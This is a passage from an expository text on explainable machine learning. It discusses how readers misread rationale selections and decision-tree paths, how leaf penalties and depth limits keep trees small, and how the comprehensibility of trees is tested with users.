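A person can trace every step correctly and still misunderstand what the steps mean. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that testing whether people can predict a model's behaviour in user studies doesn't directly show whether they have understood the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg trace many such misunderstandings to how people explain each other's behaviour. Someone who says "she drank the water because she was thirsty" gives a cause and also attributes a purpose to her. People attribute purposes to models too. Someone who notices that a translation program always makes doctors male may conclude that the program "believes" all doctors are men, although it holds no explicit beliefs. Readers can therefore infer the wrong purpose from an explanation that gives the causes correctly.

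In one of their invented examples, a selector picks out words for a predictor, as in the models they tested. The text is the film review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews. It has also learned from human explanations, which don't give a country as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then classifies the review as negative.

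The word "disappointed" is a faithful explanation in the usual sense. A reader will assume that the selector chose it because it mattered most, and will see the prediction as an innocent misreading of a mild complaint. But the prediction would have been positive if the review had been about Hawaii.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers usually take selected words either as a summary made before any decision or as evidence chosen to support a decision already made. A system that selects words first and predicts afterwards guarantees neither, because the selector can compute an answer internally and select words to match.

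The proposed remedy is to make the system do what readers expect when they are shown words as evidence. The model first makes its prediction from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the model to the same prediction on their own, and the system verifies that they do. Because the prediction comes first, the selection cannot influence it. The guarantee is modest, because the model may also have used words outside the selection, but readers can correctly treat the selected words as supporting evidence.

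Decision trees have no hidden selector, but people can read purposes into a path too. The training program picked each test for how well it separated the past cases, not because anyone thought it was a good reason. An applicant who learns that the tree tested the age of her car may think the bank considers owners of old cars irresponsible. Breiman's judge made a similar assumption about the officials in District N. Readers can also mistake a path's redundant conditions for reasons.

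Clearer wording could prevent some of this. "The system ran these tests, in this order" correctly describes a path, and "these facts alone were enough for this result" does the same for a minimal sufficient reason. If a bank's letter only lists "the reasons for your refusal", the applicant has to guess whether they are a path or a minimal sufficient reason.

### Keeping trees small and testing them

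Supporters of interpretable models can accept Lipton's argument and reply that designers should control a model's size from the start. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this by limiting the depth of ordinary trees and by including GOSDT, a program that searches for small optimal trees. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* caps depth at six, so a tree has at most 63 tests.

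A training program can also penalize each leaf. The score that McTavish and colleagues used adds 0.01 per leaf to the error rate, so an extra leaf improves the score only if it removes more than one percentage point of error. This limits the size of the best tree. With two classes, a single leaf that always predicts the more common class is wrong at most half the time, so its score is at most 0.51. A tree with 52 leaves would score at least 0.52 even if it made no errors, so the best tree can't have more than 51 leaves. If only 10% of borrowers default, the limit is 11 leaves. The four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT that Izza and colleagues checked had between five and nine leaves.

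How much this reduces accuracy depends on the problem. Rizzo and Longo's trees give some idea, because Rizzo and Longo stopped increasing the depth once more depth brought little benefit. The table shows how often the trees were right on new cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each class, so always predicting the more common of two classes scores 50%.

| Dataset | Depth limit | Leaves | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
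|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings | 6 | 14 | 94% | 94% |
| Census income | 4 | 14 | 84% | 73% |
| Bank marketing | 3 | 8 | 90% | 65% |
| Heart attack complications | 3 | 8 | 80% | 61% |

A tree with 14 leaves does very well on car ratings. On bank marketing, the 90% is misleading because the tree does much worse on one of the two classes. The researchers grew these trees with CART, which picks one test at a time. An optimal tree with the same depth limit and possible tests can't make more errors on the training data, so these figures probably understate what small trees can do, though they don't show by how much. An optimal tree could still do worse on new cases.

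Whether people can follow a decision tree depends on more than its size. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* (2014) warns that measures based only on a model's complexity are too simple and can produce models that people don't understand. Even a tree with five leaves won't help a reader who doesn't know what its features mean.

Domain experts can help people follow a faithful explanation, and they can also notice when it reveals a bad rule. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A doctor who read the rule would see the danger in using it to decide who needs urgent care, since patients with asthma would then lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

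Designers also have to test explanations on the people who will use them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that users should make their own estimate before they see the model, that software should flag unusual cases, and that the model's workings should stay hidden until someone asks for them. They hadn't yet tested these suggestions as complete designs. Slack and colleagues describe a method that involves people in training, so that the program searches for models that are accurate and easy for its users to work with. When its developers applied it to decision trees, the measure of simplicity that best suited people was the number of nodes for some datasets and the average path length for others.
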